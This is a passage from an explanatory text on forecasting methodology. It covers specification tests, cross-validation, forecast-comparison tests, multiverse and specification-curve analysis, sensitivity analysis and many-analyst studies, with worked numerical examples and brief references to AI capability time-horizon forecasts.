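If the 33-fold gap between the benchmark and real work stayed constant, it would delay a forecast without changing its shape. The gap equals about five doublings, so real work would trail the benchmark by 20 months if the doubling time were four months and by 35 months if it were seven. But Naam reports that the gap is growing, and that OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If so, real work has a longer doubling time than the benchmark,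 and no fixed correction to the benchmark will give the right date. However, four months is a short period for estimating a doubling time, and the mix of work that employees give to AI may have changed, perhaps towards harder tasks.

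## Testing one model against its data and against held-out data

OpenAI's internal figures cover four months, which is too short a record for choosing a growth curve. With more data, a forecaster can check a specification by looking for patterns in its residuals, or by fitting the model to part of the data and scoring its forecasts of the rest. Both methods catch many bad models, but neither tests a model at the distant dates or extreme predictor values that people often want forecasts for.

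### Checks on the residuals

The forecaster fits the model and plots its residuals against time, each predictor and the fitted values. A good specification leaves an even scatter around zero. Ramsey (1969) showed in *Tests for Specification Errors in Classical Linear Least-Squares Regression Analysis* that under various specification errors the residuals are still normally distributed but no longer have a mean of zero. A stretch of mostly positive or mostly negative residuals therefore suggests a specification error.

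The line fitted to the five observations from 100 to 146 left residuals with the signs +, −, −, −, +. This pattern suggests a curve that bends upwards, but it can easily arise by chance with five points. The residuals from a least-squares line with a constant always sum to zero, so they must change sign somewhere.

Ramsey's RESET (Regression Equation Specification Error Test) replaces the judgement by eye with a calculation:

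1. Fit the model and compute its fitted values, ŷ.
2. Fit it again with powers of ŷ as extra predictors. lmtest's *RESET Test*, a function for the statistical language R, adds ŷ² and ŷ³ by default.
3. Test whether the extra terms improve the fit by more than chance would.

Because ŷ combines all the predictors, ŷ² contains their squares and the products of each pair. One extra coefficient on ŷ² can therefore pick up many kinds of curvature.

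In the five-point example, adding ŷ² amounts to adding t², which fits the data exactly, so RESET rejects the line. If each observation also contained random noise with a standard deviation of 2, the coefficient on t² would have a true value of 0.5 and a standard error of 2/√14 = 0.53. A 5% test would then reject the line only 9% of the time, compared with 5% if the line were correct. With ten observations on the same curve, the standard error would fall to 0.09 and the expected t-ratio would be almost 6, so the test would nearly always reject the line.

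Baum (2009) points out in *Ramsey test interpretation* that RESET tests only the functional form of the predictors already in the model. It does not detect a missing predictor, although the statistics program Stata labels it an omitted-variables test. A simulation in *RESET* (2022) generated wages for 1,000 people from education and a second variable, then left the second variable out of the model. The test gave a p-value of 0.94, so it found no sign of a problem. The omitted variable rose in a straight line with education, so the coefficient on education absorbed its effect, just as the coefficient of 3.5 did in the earlier example with x₁ and x₂.

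The Box-Cox transformation, which the statisticians George Box and David Cox proposed in 1964, helps to choose between modelling an outcome and modelling its logarithm. It replaces y with

(y^λ − 1) / λ

A λ of 1 leaves the shape of the outcome unchanged, and as λ approaches 0 the expression becomes ln y. The forecaster tries many values of λ, fits a line to the transformed outcome each time, and picks the value that maximizes

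−(n/2) ln(SSR/n) + (λ − 1) Σ ln y

where SSR is the sum of squared residuals. The second term corrects for the change of scale. Without it, logarithms would nearly always appear to win, because the logarithm of 146 is only about 5 and its residuals are tiny.

The best λ for the five observations is about 0.08, which is close to a logarithm. The forecast for time 30 is then about 1,340, compared with 1,713 for λ = 0, 656 for λ = 0.5 and 444 for λ = 1. If the noise had a standard deviation of 2, the usual 95% interval for λ would include both 0 and 1. The method also considers only power transformations, so it cannot find a ceiling or a threshold. Separate tests can be used to choose between logarithms and levels, but Estima, which publishes the statistical program RATS, warns that some of them can reject both options or accept both.

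### Hiding part of the data

In k-fold cross-validation, the forecaster randomly divides the observations into k groups, often five or ten. They fit the model k times, each time leaving out a different group and forecasting its values, then average the squared errors. The procedure works well when the observations are independent, as with unrelated households in a survey.

Neighbouring observations in a time series tend to be similar, and cross-validation with random groups keeps most neighbours of a hidden observation in the data used to fit the model. Suppose that an outcome moves up or down each year by an independent random amount with a variance of 1. Averaging the values on either side of a missing year estimates the missing value with an expected squared error of 0.5, while a forecast ten years ahead has an expected squared error of 10. Cross-validation would therefore make a model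 that follows neighbouring observations closely look 20 times more accurate than it is ten years ahead.

Rolling-origin evaluation keeps the data in time order. The forecaster picks an early date, estimates the model using only the data up to then, forecasts a fixed number of periods ahead and records the error, then moves the date forward one period and repeats. Rossi describes this as mimicking what a forecaster would have done in real time. Doing this requires the figures that were available at each date, since statistical agencies keep revising them. For example, the figure for December 2000 output that a researcher downloads a year later may differ from the one a forecaster had at the time.

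The table applies these methods to the straight line through the five observations. Leave-one-out is cross-validation with a single observation in each group.

| Check | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| In-sample residuals | 0.7 |
| Leave-one-out, middle three observations | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out, first and last observations | 6.3 |
| Rolling origin, one period ahead | 4.5 |
| Rolling origin, two periods ahead | 17.4 |

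The line looks accurate when there are data on both sides of the held-out observation, but much worse when it extrapolates by even one period. It also forecasts too low in all three rolling-origin tests, so the forecaster should look at the individual errors as well as their average.

A rolling-origin test needs a long record when the horizon is long. With 50 years of data and the first forecast made after year 20, there are 21 forecasts ten years ahead, but only three of them cover separate decades. A forecaster who tries a hundred specifications on the same held-out years and keeps the best has in effect fitted the model to those years.

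### Comparing two forecasts

When one model has a smaller rolling-origin error than another, the difference may be luck. The usual test for this comes from the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano, who published it in 1995. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, set out the version now in common use. Its inputs are the two models' errors, e₁ and e₂, for the same T outcomes. For each outcome, compute

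d = e₁² − e₂²

and let d̄ be the average. If the forecasts are equally accurate, d averages zero in the long run. The test statistic is

√(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) × d̄/ω

where h is the number of periods ahead and ω² is an estimate of the long-run variance of d. For one-period forecasts, ω² is just the variance of d. Forecasts several periods ahead share some of the same shocks, so ω² also includes twice the covariances between values of d up to h − 1 periods apart. The forecaster compares the result with a t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom.

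Suppose the second of two one-period forecasts has a squared error that is 0.5 lower on average, and the difference in squared errors, d, has a standard deviation of 1.2. With ten forecasts, the statistic is 3 × 0.5/1.2 = 1.25, well short of the 2.26 needed for significance at the 5% level. With the same mean and standard deviation, it would take 26 forecasts for the difference to be significant. An insignificant result from a short record is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good.

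With few forecasts and a long horizon, the test can fail because the estimate of ω² can be negative. In simulations with forecasts six periods ahead, Harvey and colleagues found that this happened about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and more than 40% with eight. They cite several published comparisons that used fewer than 25 forecasts at horizons of six periods or more. They recommend a variant by Laura Coroneo and Fabrizio Iacone, which performed best in their simulations of forecasts more than one period ahead.

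A less accurate forecast can still contain useful information. One forecast *encompasses* another if mixing in the second doesn't improve it. In the mixture (1 − δ)f₁ + δf₂, the weight that minimizes the mean squared error is

δ = (E₁₁ − E₁₂) / (E₁₁ + E₂₂ − 2E₁₂)

where E₁₁ and E₂₂ are the two mean squared errors and E₁₂ is the average product of the errors. The first forecast encompasses the second if δ is zero. To test this, the forecaster uses the same statistic with d = e₁(e₁ − e₂).

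For example, suppose the two forecasts have mean squared errors of 4 and 5. If E₁₂ is 4, δ is zero and the second forecast adds nothing. If E₁₂ is 1, δ is 3/7 and the mixture has a mean squared error of 2.7, a third lower than that of the better forecast. A forecaster who ran only the accuracy test might have discarded the second model.

### Why sample-splitting can choose badly

Testing on held-out data seems safer than choosing by in-sample fit with a penalty such as AIC. Hirano and Wright (2017), in *Forecasting with Model Uncertainty*, found that it often leads to worse forecasts. They studied predictors whose coefficients are small relative to their standard errors, where the choice is hard, and compared three procedures:

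- Choose the predictors by AIC on all the data and estimate the coefficients on all the data.
- Choose them by rolling-origin errors, then estimate on all the data.
- Choose them by AIC on the first half of the data and estimate on the second half.

Hirano and Wright's *Supplement to "Forecasting with Model Uncertainty"* (2017) gives the average results for three candidate predictors whose true coefficients lie anywhere within three standard errors of zero. The table shows how far the mean squared forecast error exceeds the noise variance, in units of the noise variance divided by the number of observations. With 100 observations, a figure of 6.51 means a mean squared forecast error 6.5% above the noise variance.

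| Procedure | Conventional | With bootstrap averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all three predictors | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| AIC on all the data | 3.80 | 3.03 |
| Rolling-origin selection | 4.57 | 2.84 |
| Split sample | 6.51 | 3.39 |

In a 2015 draft of their study, Hirano and Wright use a simple regression to explain the problem with rolling-origin scores. When the errors are normal, the coefficients estimated from the full sample contain all the information in the data about the true coefficients. Rolling-origin scores also depend on whether the lucky and unlucky shocks happened to fall early or late in the sample, which is irrelevant to next period's forecast. Splitting the sample has the same problem and leaves only half the data for estimating the coefficients.

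Bootstrap averaging, or *bagging*, removes most of the irrelevant noise. The forecaster draws a new sample of the same size from the original observations, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They run the whole procedure on the new sample, including the choice of predictors, and record the coefficients. After doing this perhaps 100 times, they average the coefficients, using zero whenever a predictor was left out. A predictor that only just passes or fails selection then gets a reduced coefficient instead of its full coefficient or zero. A drawback is that the redrawn samples no longer follow the order in which the data became available.

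The ranking in the table depends on the true coefficients. If they can be up to six standard errors from zero, AIC with bagging slightly outperforms rolling-origin selection with bagging, at 3.11 against 3.26. When only one of many candidates matters, the split sample with bagging does best.

The ranking also changes when the coefficients drift. In a simulation with 100 observations and one predictor whose true coefficient was always zero, the conventional split sample had a smaller error than AIC or rolling-origin selection. When the coefficient instead moved randomly by about 0.04 each period, the split sample's error was 9.9% above the noise variance, compared with 6.3% for AIC and 6.0% for rolling-origin selection. This slight advantage gives some support for rolling-origin selection, but it doesn't make up for the accuracy the method loses when the coefficients are stable.

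### Is global warming accelerating?

Climate researchers using nearly the same data recently disagreed about whether global warming has accelerated. Claudie Beaulieu and colleagues, using temperatures up to 2023, could not detect a recent surge in warming. Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf, using one more year of data, found acceleration with over 98% confidence. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) examines how much the answer depends on the test.

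The study used five monthly temperature records from 1970 to 2025 and fitted

temperature = α + λt + β·g(t) + effects of El Niño and the sun + error

If β is zero, warming proceeds at a constant rate, and if β is positive, it accelerates. Vera-Valdés tried three versions of g. The first is t², which makes the warming rate rise by the same amount every decade. The second is t·log(t), which makes the rate rise by less each decade. The third has an exponent estimated from the data.

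With t² or t·log(t), β was positive and significant at the 5% level in all five records. Because one warm month tends to follow another, Vera-Valdés required a t-ratio of about 2.5 instead of the usual 1.96. The t² and t·log(t) results are not independent evidence, because the two terms have a correlation of 0.97 after removing the straight line. The version with a free exponent also gave a positive β in all five records, but less precisely.

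To find when the acceleration became detectable, Vera-Valdés started with data for 1970 to 1990 and repeated the test as each month was added, 432 times in all. Running that many tests produces false alarms, so the study raised the threshold for detection. With t·log(t), the test detected acceleration in July 2023 in the record of the US agency NOAA, in September 2023 in NASA's and in July 2024 in the European ERA5, but never in the HadCRUT and Berkeley Earth records. With the original threshold, it would have detected acceleration in the first three records six to seven and a half years earlier. Without the adjustment for El Niño and the sun, neither fixed curve ever passed the threshold.

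Extending the trends to 2050 shows how much the functional form affects the forecast. Each range spans the temperature records, and levels are in degrees above a baseline period.

| Trend | Warming rate in 2025, °C per decade | Rate in 2050 | Level in 2050, °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.20–0.22 | 0.20–0.22 | about 1.9 |
| With t·log(t) | 0.25–0.28 | 0.27–0.31 | 1.96–2.16 |
| With t² | 0.28–0.32 | 0.35–0.42 | 2.18–2.38 |
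| Free exponent | 0.33–0.45 | higher still | 2.50–3.48 |

The line's level in 2050 is an approximation from the quadratic. A least-squares line through T decades of a trend that accelerates by a per decade falls short of that trend, s decades after the start, by

½a(s² − sT + T²/6)

With a = 0.033, T = 5.6 and s = 8, the shortfall is 0.4°C. The quadratic's warming rate in 2050 is almost twice the line's.

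The tests give good grounds for rejecting the straight line, but they don't show which curve should replace it. The quadratic fits the sample better than t·log(t) in every record, yet the 95% bands of their projections overlap at every date to 2050. Vera-Valdés treats the projections as extrapolations, not forecasts, because they include no information about future emissions.

### Collecting data where the curves disagree

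All of these checks score a model where observations exist, but candidate models often differ most where there are none. The logistic model that outperformed its rivals for four censuses passed every test available in 1950, and the comparisons of 800 economic specifications did not rule out dozens that forecast very different losses from warming. More data of the same kind, such as more warm-weather shuttle launches, do not necessarily help.

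The remedy is to collect observations where the candidate models make different predictions. *Fairness Under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (Osei, 2026) describes a simulation in which a program divided a budget between two groups using imperfect predictions of how much each person would benefit. The program made the groups' predicted benefits equal, but their true benefits differed, and the difference grew with the size of the prediction errors.

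Osei first varied the size of the errors, σ, from 0 to 3 and ran 100 simulations at each step. A power curve fitted to the results had an exponent of 0.97, so it was almost a straight line. A curve that levels off, c(1 − e^(−σ/τ)), fitted better, but the estimate of τ, which sets how soon the curve bends, was 8.3, far outside the range tested. Osei concluded that it was impossible to tell from these data whether the curve truly levels off or only bends slowly.

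A second set of simulations, with errors up to 20, settled the question in favor of a curve. The straight line's typical error was 30 times that of the best curve, and τ fell to about 3.95, inside the range. The final curve had an estimated ceiling of 0.155, whereas a straight line from zero through its value at 3 would have reached 0.55 at 20.

Osei could choose any error size, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. NASA could have tested O-rings at 31°F, and METR can write longer tasks, but nobody can collect data from 2050 now. A forecaster with only a time trend can sometimes extend the data backwards, which helps if the same process produced the older data. Otherwise, they can look for another quantity for which the curves already give different values. For von Foerster's hyperbola, that was the growth rate, which departed from the formula decades before the population total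 did.

### When the best model stops being best

Held-out tests also assume that the future will resemble the held-out years. Suppose model A has a mean squared error of 1 for 40 years, and then a structural break raises it to 3, while model B's stays at 1.5 throughout. Ten years after the break, A's average over the 50 years is 1.4 and B's is 1.5. A forecaster who picks the model with the lower average chooses A, although B's mean squared error has been half of A's since the break.

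Rossi gives an example in which forecasts of the pound-dollar exchange rate based on the two countries' interest rates had a mean squared error of 0.0249, against 0.0245 for a forecast of no change. The average difference was not statistically significant. In tests over shorter periods, however, the interest-rate model was significantly better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards.

Averages can hide bias in the same way. The Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts were too low in the 1970s and too high for two decades after 1980. A conventional test for bias over the whole period gave a p-value of 0.81, because the early and late errors cancelled out. The *fluctuation test* repeats the comparison in a moving window, with a stricter threshold to allow for the repetition, and it rejected the claim that the forecasts were unbiased.

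A model's forecasts can become less accurate even if its coefficients stay the same. If the outcome is βx plus noise with a variance of 1, a model that ignores x has a mean squared error of 1 + β² times the variance of x. With β fixed at 1, an increase in the variance of x from 0.25 to 4 raises that error from 1.25 to 5. Coefficients can also change without affecting accuracy, if the changes offset each other. Rossi therefore recommends testing the forecasts' performance over time rather than testing for breaks in the coefficients.

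Break tests can also detect a sudden change that never happened. Vera-Valdés proved that, given enough data, a test for a sudden change in the warming rate will reject a constant rate and give a date for the change even if warming has accelerated smoothly all along. A forecaster who took that date as a real break might discard all the earlier data and fit a straight line to the rest. That line would forecast too little warming if the acceleration continued.

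## Running many specifications and reporting the spread

Several specifications often pass tests on past data, and a structural break can reverse their ranking. A forecaster who can't tell which one is right can run all the defensible ones, report how far their forecasts differ, and identify which choices cause the differences. The study of 800 economic specifications did this for losses from warming.

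### Changing one choice at a time

Most forecasters use a simpler method called *one-at-a-time* sensitivity analysis. They start with a preferred specification, change one choice, note the new forecast, and change it back before moving on to the next choice.

Suppose an outcome now stands at about 100, and a forecaster wants its value in 30 years. There are three choices to make, each with two reasonable options:

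- Functional form: a line or an exponential.
- Growth: estimated from the whole record, which gives 2 units (or 2%) a year, or from the last decade, which gives 4 units (or 4%).
- Starting level: the latest observation, 100, or the current value of a smoothed trend, 90, in case the latest observation was unusually high.

A line that starts at 100 and uses the whole record's growth of 2 a year gives a 30-year forecast of 100 + 30 × 2 = 160. Switching to an exponential raises the forecast to 181, using the last decade's growth raises it to 220, and starting from 90 lowers it to 150. A forecaster who changed only one choice at a time would report a range of 150 to 220. Adding the two increases gives 160 + 21 + 60 = 241, but making both changes together gives 324, because the exponential then grows by 4% a year from 100.

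The missing 83 is an interaction between the two choices. Replacing the line with an exponential adds 21 to the forecast when growth is slow and 104 when it is fast, because compounding matters more at higher growth rates. Changing one choice at a time cannot reveal this. The choices also interacted in the forecasts of AI time horizons, where the starting horizon mattered far less under a superexponential curve than under an exponential.

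The one-at-a-time method misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of choices grows. With three two-option choices, it tries four of the eight combinations, and with ten it tries 11 of 1,024.

### Running every combination

The fuller procedure has four steps:

1. List the defensible options for each choice, preferably before seeing any forecasts, and record the reasons for leaving others out.
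2. Run every combination.
3. Sort the forecasts and mark which options produced each one.
4. Split the variance of the forecasts among the choices.

Steps 2 and 3 give this table for the example.

| Forecast | Functional form | Growth estimated from | Starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Line | Whole record | 90 |
| 160 | Line | Whole record | 100 |
| 163 | Exponential | Whole record | 90 |
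| 181 | Exponential | Whole record | 100 |
| 210 | Line | Last decade | 90 |
| 220 | Line | Last decade | 100 |
| 292 | Exponential | Last decade | 90 |
| 324 | Exponential | Last decade | 100 |

The four lowest forecasts all use the whole record and the four highest all use the last decade, so the choice of period affects the forecast most. The starting level alternates down the table and has little effect.

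The usual tool for step 4 is *variance-based sensitivity analysis*, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol developed and Andrea Saltelli and his colleagues extended and popularized. It gives each choice two numbers:

first-order share of choice i = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

total share of choice i = E[Var(Y | all choices except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

Here Y is the forecast and Xᵢ is the option taken for choice i. The first-order share is the variance of the average forecasts for each option, divided by the variance of all the forecasts. The lines average 185 and the exponentials 240, so each average lies 27.6 from the overall mean of 212.6. The variance between the groups is 27.6², or about 760, and the variance of all eight forecasts is 3,621, so the functional form accounts for 21% of it. The total share is the variance that remains when every other choice is fixed, averaged over all the ways of fixing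 them and divided by the same overall variance, so it includes interactions with the other choices.

| Choice | First-order share | Total share |
|---|---|---|
| Period used to estimate growth | 66% | 76% |
| Functional form | 21% | 31% |
| Starting level | 2% | 3% |

The first-order shares add up to 89%, and interactions account for the remaining 11%. The total shares add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts towards every choice involved in it.

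These shares depend as much on which options the forecaster listed as on the problem itself. If the forecaster had compared growth rates of 2.5% and 3.5% instead of 2% and 4%, the period would have looked less important. Variance-based methods also need a probability for each option, and the calculation above implicitly gave every option the same one.

Large grids can require a lot of computation. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science*, examined what explains the generosity of welfare states in 33 countries. Their 18 predictors allow 262,143 sets, and they combined each set with seven country samples, three periods, six measures of the outcome, four sets of country and year constants and three kinds of standard error, for a total of about 396 million regressions. They showed that a much smaller random sample of these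 regressions gives nearly the same distribution of results.

They also ranked the choices with a method that takes little computation. The computer picks a specification at random, changes one choice at random and records whether the result changes between significantly positive, significantly negative and not significant. It does this 50,000 times. A forecaster could record the change in the forecast instead. The method still changes one choice at a time, but it does so from many starting points, so it picks up interactions that don't show up from a single baseline. In the example, switching from a line to an exponential adds 21 at the original baseline and 55 on average over the grid.

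### From extreme bounds to the specification curve

Economists began doing this with predictors. In 1983 Edward Leamer argued that readers of a regression could not trust it without knowing how the result would change under other reasonable specifications, and he returned to the argument in 1985. His method, *extreme bounds analysis*, starts with one predictor of interest and divides the others into those that every model must include and those that are doubtful. The analyst runs the regression with many different sets of doubtful predictors and records

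lower bound = the smallest value of (coefficient − 2 standard errors)

upper bound = the largest value of (coefficient + 2 standard errors)

If both bounds have the same sign, the result is robust. Otherwise it is fragile.

In 1992, Ross Levine and David Renelt ran many specifications of regressions that explain why some countries grow faster than others. They kept investment, initial income, school enrolment and population growth in every model and varied which other predictors they added, up to three at a time. Almost all of the relations that other economists had published were fragile, but the positive relation between growth and the share of output that a country invests was robust.

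Xavier Sala-i-Martin thought the extreme bounds test too strict, since a single odd regression among thousands is enough to fail a predictor. In 1997 he tested 59 predictors of economic growth, each with every possible set of three from the other 58, which makes 30,856 regressions per predictor and about 1.8 million in all. He looked at the whole distribution of estimates rather than the extremes, and counted a predictor as related to growth if at least 95% of the distribution lay on one side of zero. By that standard 22 of the 59 passed, whereas almost none passed the extreme bounds test, so the choice of how to summarize the spread can also reverse the conclusion.

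For a forecast, the extreme bounds are the lowest and highest forecasts on the list, 150 and 324 in the example. They are easy to understand, but they depend entirely on the two most unusual specifications.

Leamer's successors mostly varied the predictors. In 2016 Sara Steegen, Francis Tuerlinckx, Andrew Gelman and Wolf Vanpaemel extended the idea to data preparation, such as which observations to exclude and how to divide people into groups, and called it *multiverse analysis*. They reanalyzed a psychology study that linked women's fertility and relationship status to their political attitudes, using options that the original researchers had adopted in other publications, which gave between 120 and 210 specifications for each result. Some later multiverse analyses have included billions of specifications.

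Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson developed the *specification curve* and published its final form in 2020. The analyst lists the specifications that are sensible tests of the question, statistically valid and not redundant, then plots their estimates from lowest to highest. Marks under each estimate show the options behind it, much like the sorted table above.

The last step in "Specification Curve Analysis" is a joint test. All the specifications use the same data, so one lucky sample can make many of them significant at once, and even a 30% share of significant results could be due to chance. The analyst therefore creates hundreds of data sets in which the effect is absent, for example by shuffling the predictor among the observations, and runs every specification on each. The p-value is the share of these data sets in which the median estimate, or the number of significant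 results, is at least as extreme as in the real data. The paper's best-known example examines a claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people. Only about 2% of more than 1,700 specifications gave a significant effect.

The test has no exact counterpart for a forecast of population in 2100, because there is no hypothesis of "no effect" to compare the forecast with. Forecasters can use it more narrowly, to check whether a group of specifications that use a predictor forecast better than the same specifications with that predictor scrambled. Guo and colleagues used a similar resampling test on stock returns.

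Multiverse methods come closest to forecasting when they are used to estimate excess mortality, an application listed in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026). Excess deaths are actual deaths minus a forecast of deaths in normal times. Suppose a country recorded 500, 505, 510, 515 and 520 thousand deaths in five successive years and then 560 thousand in a pandemic year. Forecasting with the five-year average gives an excess of 50 thousand, while continuing the linear trend gives 35 thousand, which is 30% lower. Averaging over different years would also change the estimate.

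### How a small departure moves the forecast

A grid compares separate options. Some choices are matters of degree, and for these a forecaster can calculate how fast the forecast changes as an assumption starts to fail. Magnus and Vasnev (2013), in *Practical use of sensitivity in econometrics with an illustration to forecast combinations*, write the forecast as a function of a quantity θ that the model assumes to be zero:

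ŷ(θ) ≈ ŷ(0) + S × θ

The *local sensitivity*, S, is the slope of the forecast with respect to θ at θ = 0. θ might be the autocorrelation of the errors, which measures how strongly this month's error resembles last month's.

A diagnostic test checks whether θ is zero, while sensitivity analysis measures how much θ matters for the forecast. Magnus and Vasnev proved in earlier work that in large samples the common diagnostic tests are statistically independent of the sensitivity. A model can fail a test for autocorrelation even if allowing for autocorrelation would barely change its forecast, or pass when the forecast would change a lot.

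No general threshold separates large sensitivities from small ones, because a 1% change that is routine for a share price would be enormous for a bond yield. Magnus and Vasnev suggest setting the threshold by dividing the largest tolerable change in the forecast by the largest plausible autocorrelation, θ. If someone forecasting a bond yield can accept a change of 0.1 percentage points, and θ might be as high as 0.5, the threshold is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A model with a sensitivity of 0.4 exceeds this threshold, so its forecast could move by more than the tolerable amount, about 0.2 percentage points.

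Magnus and Vasnev applied the method to interest rates on euro-area government bonds with maturities of one to 15 years, which they forecast with economic predictors such as inflation and unemployment. The individual models' sensitivities became unstable in 2009, during the financial crisis. They took this as evidence that sensitivity, unlike past forecast errors, is forward-looking. But the crisis was well under way by then, so this is weak evidence that sensitivity gives early warning.

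Low sensitivity also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A flat line through the average of three scattered points is very stable but may forecast poorly. From mid-2005 to 2011, Magnus and Vasnev's weighted combinations of models had typical errors of at least 0.37 percentage points, while a forecast of no change had errors of 0.15 to 0.22. The combinations roughly matched the no-change forecast only when they included it.

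The slope is also misleading for large departures. For the five observations from 100 to 146, the Box-Cox forecast for time 30 fell from 1,713 at λ = 0 to about 1,340 at λ = 0.08. Extending that slope to λ = 1, where the model is a straight line, gives a forecast of roughly −2,900, but the model's actual forecast there is 444.

One remedy is to calculate the sensitivity at many different input values. Boudreau, Thompson and colleagues did this in *Sensitivity analysis of epidemic forecasting and spreading on networks* (2025) for forecasts of whether a new outbreak will become a large epidemic. Their inputs were the probabilities that an infected person infects nobody, one other person, two others and so on. For each combination of the average number infected and the variation between people, they made 1,000 tiny random changes to these probabilities and recorded how much the forecast changed.

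An epidemic becomes possible when each infected person infects more than one other on average. The forecast is most sensitive near that threshold if people differ little in how many others they infect, but at higher averages if a few people cause most infections. A forecaster who knew only the first pattern would be overconfident about the second kind of disease. This analysis varies a model's inputs and keeps its equations fixed, so it would not reveal errors in the equations.

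### Seventy-three teams with the same data

A multiverse contains the options that one analyst thinks of. Researchers can also test how much the choices matter by giving many analysts the same data and seeing what they do. These studies estimate effects rather than make forecasts, but the analysts face much the same decisions about samples, measures, predictors and functional forms.

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 73 teams of social scientists to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Each team received the same data for 31 countries, consisting of immigration figures and survey answers about government help with matters such as pensions, jobs and health care. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, so no one needed a striking result to be published.

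The teams submitted 1,261 models, no two identical, and 1,253 produced results. A little more than half of the estimates were not significantly different from zero, a quarter were significantly negative, and 16.9% were significantly positive. The teams reached 89 conclusions (some teams drew two). They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23, and judged in 12 that the data could not test it.

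Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the spread. They recorded 166 decisions and used the 107 that at least three teams had made. The research design explained 2.6% of the variance in the estimates, and the researchers' expertise and beliefs explained at most another 1.2%. About 95% remained unexplained.

That phrase may overstate the mystery. They also simulated 2,304 models from 23 known decisions, and a regression on those decisions explained only about 16% of the variance. The data were fixed, so the choices fully determined every result, and the rest of the variance presumably came from combinations of choices that the regression did not include. The real models probably contained many such interactions as well. Breznau and colleagues looked for them, but with 87 team-level cases they could not include more than about seven at once.

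The sociologist Per Engzell raised a different objection in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (2023). Engzell pointed out that the teams had tested several hypotheses, because there were two main measures of immigration and six of policy support. Much of the variation was between models from the same team, and the 174 estimates in the study the project started from covered a similarly broad range. That study had mostly failed to support the hypothesis, and most of the new estimates were close to zero, so Engzell thought the exercise might count as a successful replication.

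Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered in *Reply to Engzell* that they wanted to reproduce a common situation, in which researchers have a loosely worded hypothesis and data that seem suitable. They said they had never meant to find the best test of the hypothesis.

The influence of the teams' political views was also disputed. Borjas and Breznau reported in *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* that pro-immigration teams found more positive effects of immigration on support for social programs, and anti-immigration teams found more negative ones. Five design decisions accounted for about 68% of the gap, according to PsyPost's *158 scientists used the same data but their politics predicted the results*. *Science Advances* published a version of the study in January 2026.

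Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, replied that the result depended on a coding error that in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams. Once they corrected it, the effect of ideology was no longer significant. Breznau and Borjas (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, rejected the correction and noted that their critics had checked more than ten studies and found every one fragile. That record does little to show whether the 80 data points belong in the analysis.

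Critics had also suspected that many-analyst projects pick unusually contentious questions. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a project led by Balázs Aczél and Barnabás Szászi, avoided this by drawing a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. At least five analysts independently reanalyzed one claim from each study, producing 504 reanalyses in total.

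The reanalyses reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, found no effect or an unclear one 24% of the time, and found the opposite effect 2% of the time. The effect sizes agreed much less well, with only 34% of the estimates within 0.05 standard deviations of the original and 57% within 0.20. The disagreement about size matters more for forecasting, because a forecast needs a number as well as a direction. Observational studies were also less robust than experiments, and most forecasts rest on observational data.

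### What the share of agreeing specifications means

The share of specifications in a multiverse that produce a result is not the probability of that result. If 80% of the specifications forecast a value above 200, it does not follow that the chance of exceeding 200 is 80%, because nobody drew the specifications at random from a population in which the true one is equally likely to be any of them. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, call this mistake an "illusion of probability", a term from a 2022 survey of multiverse graphs. The survey recommended treating every result from a justified specification as possible, however rarely it occurs. Rohrer and colleagues accept the logic but doubt that many readers will resist reading the shares as probabilities.

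Adding near-duplicate specifications can easily change the share of forecasts above a given value. In the example, four of the eight forecasts exceed 200. Suppose the forecaster replaces "the last decade" with the last nine, ten, eleven and twelve years, each of which gives growth of about 4. The grid now has 20 specifications, and 16 of their forecasts exceed 200. The share has risen from 50% to 80%, although the forecaster has learned almost nothing.

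Summary statistics that count every specification equally have the same problem. *Stress contagion in school*, a multiverse analysis with 9,240 models, describes the *robustness ratio* that Cristobal Young and Katherine Holsteen proposed in 2017:

robustness ratio = mean estimate / √(σₛ² + σₘ²)

Here σₛ is the average standard error and σₘ is the standard deviation of the estimates across models. The denominator combines parameter and model uncertainty, and a ratio above 2 counts as robust. Suppose three models give estimates of 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard error of 0.8. The ratio is 2/√(0.64 + 0.67) = 1.75. Adding six near-copies of the middle model lowers σₘ and raises the ratio to 2.15, so repetition alone makes the result count as robust.

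Including bad specifications can make the uncertainty look far larger than it is. If the forecaster in the example also estimated growth from the last two years and got 8%, the highest forecast would jump from 324 to 1,006, even though two years of data are a poor basis for a 30-year forecast.

In 2021 Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad proposed sorting the choices before running any specifications. Equivalent options belong in one multiverse. If one option measures the outcome worse, gives a biased estimate or answers a different question, the analyst should use the other. When the analyst cannot tell whether options are equivalent, they recommended separate multiverses. Rohrer and colleagues find these distinctions sensible but expect the uncertain category to be very common, since social scientists rarely agree on what causes what. They also warn that researchers could decide which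 options are equivalent after seeing which ones support their conclusion.

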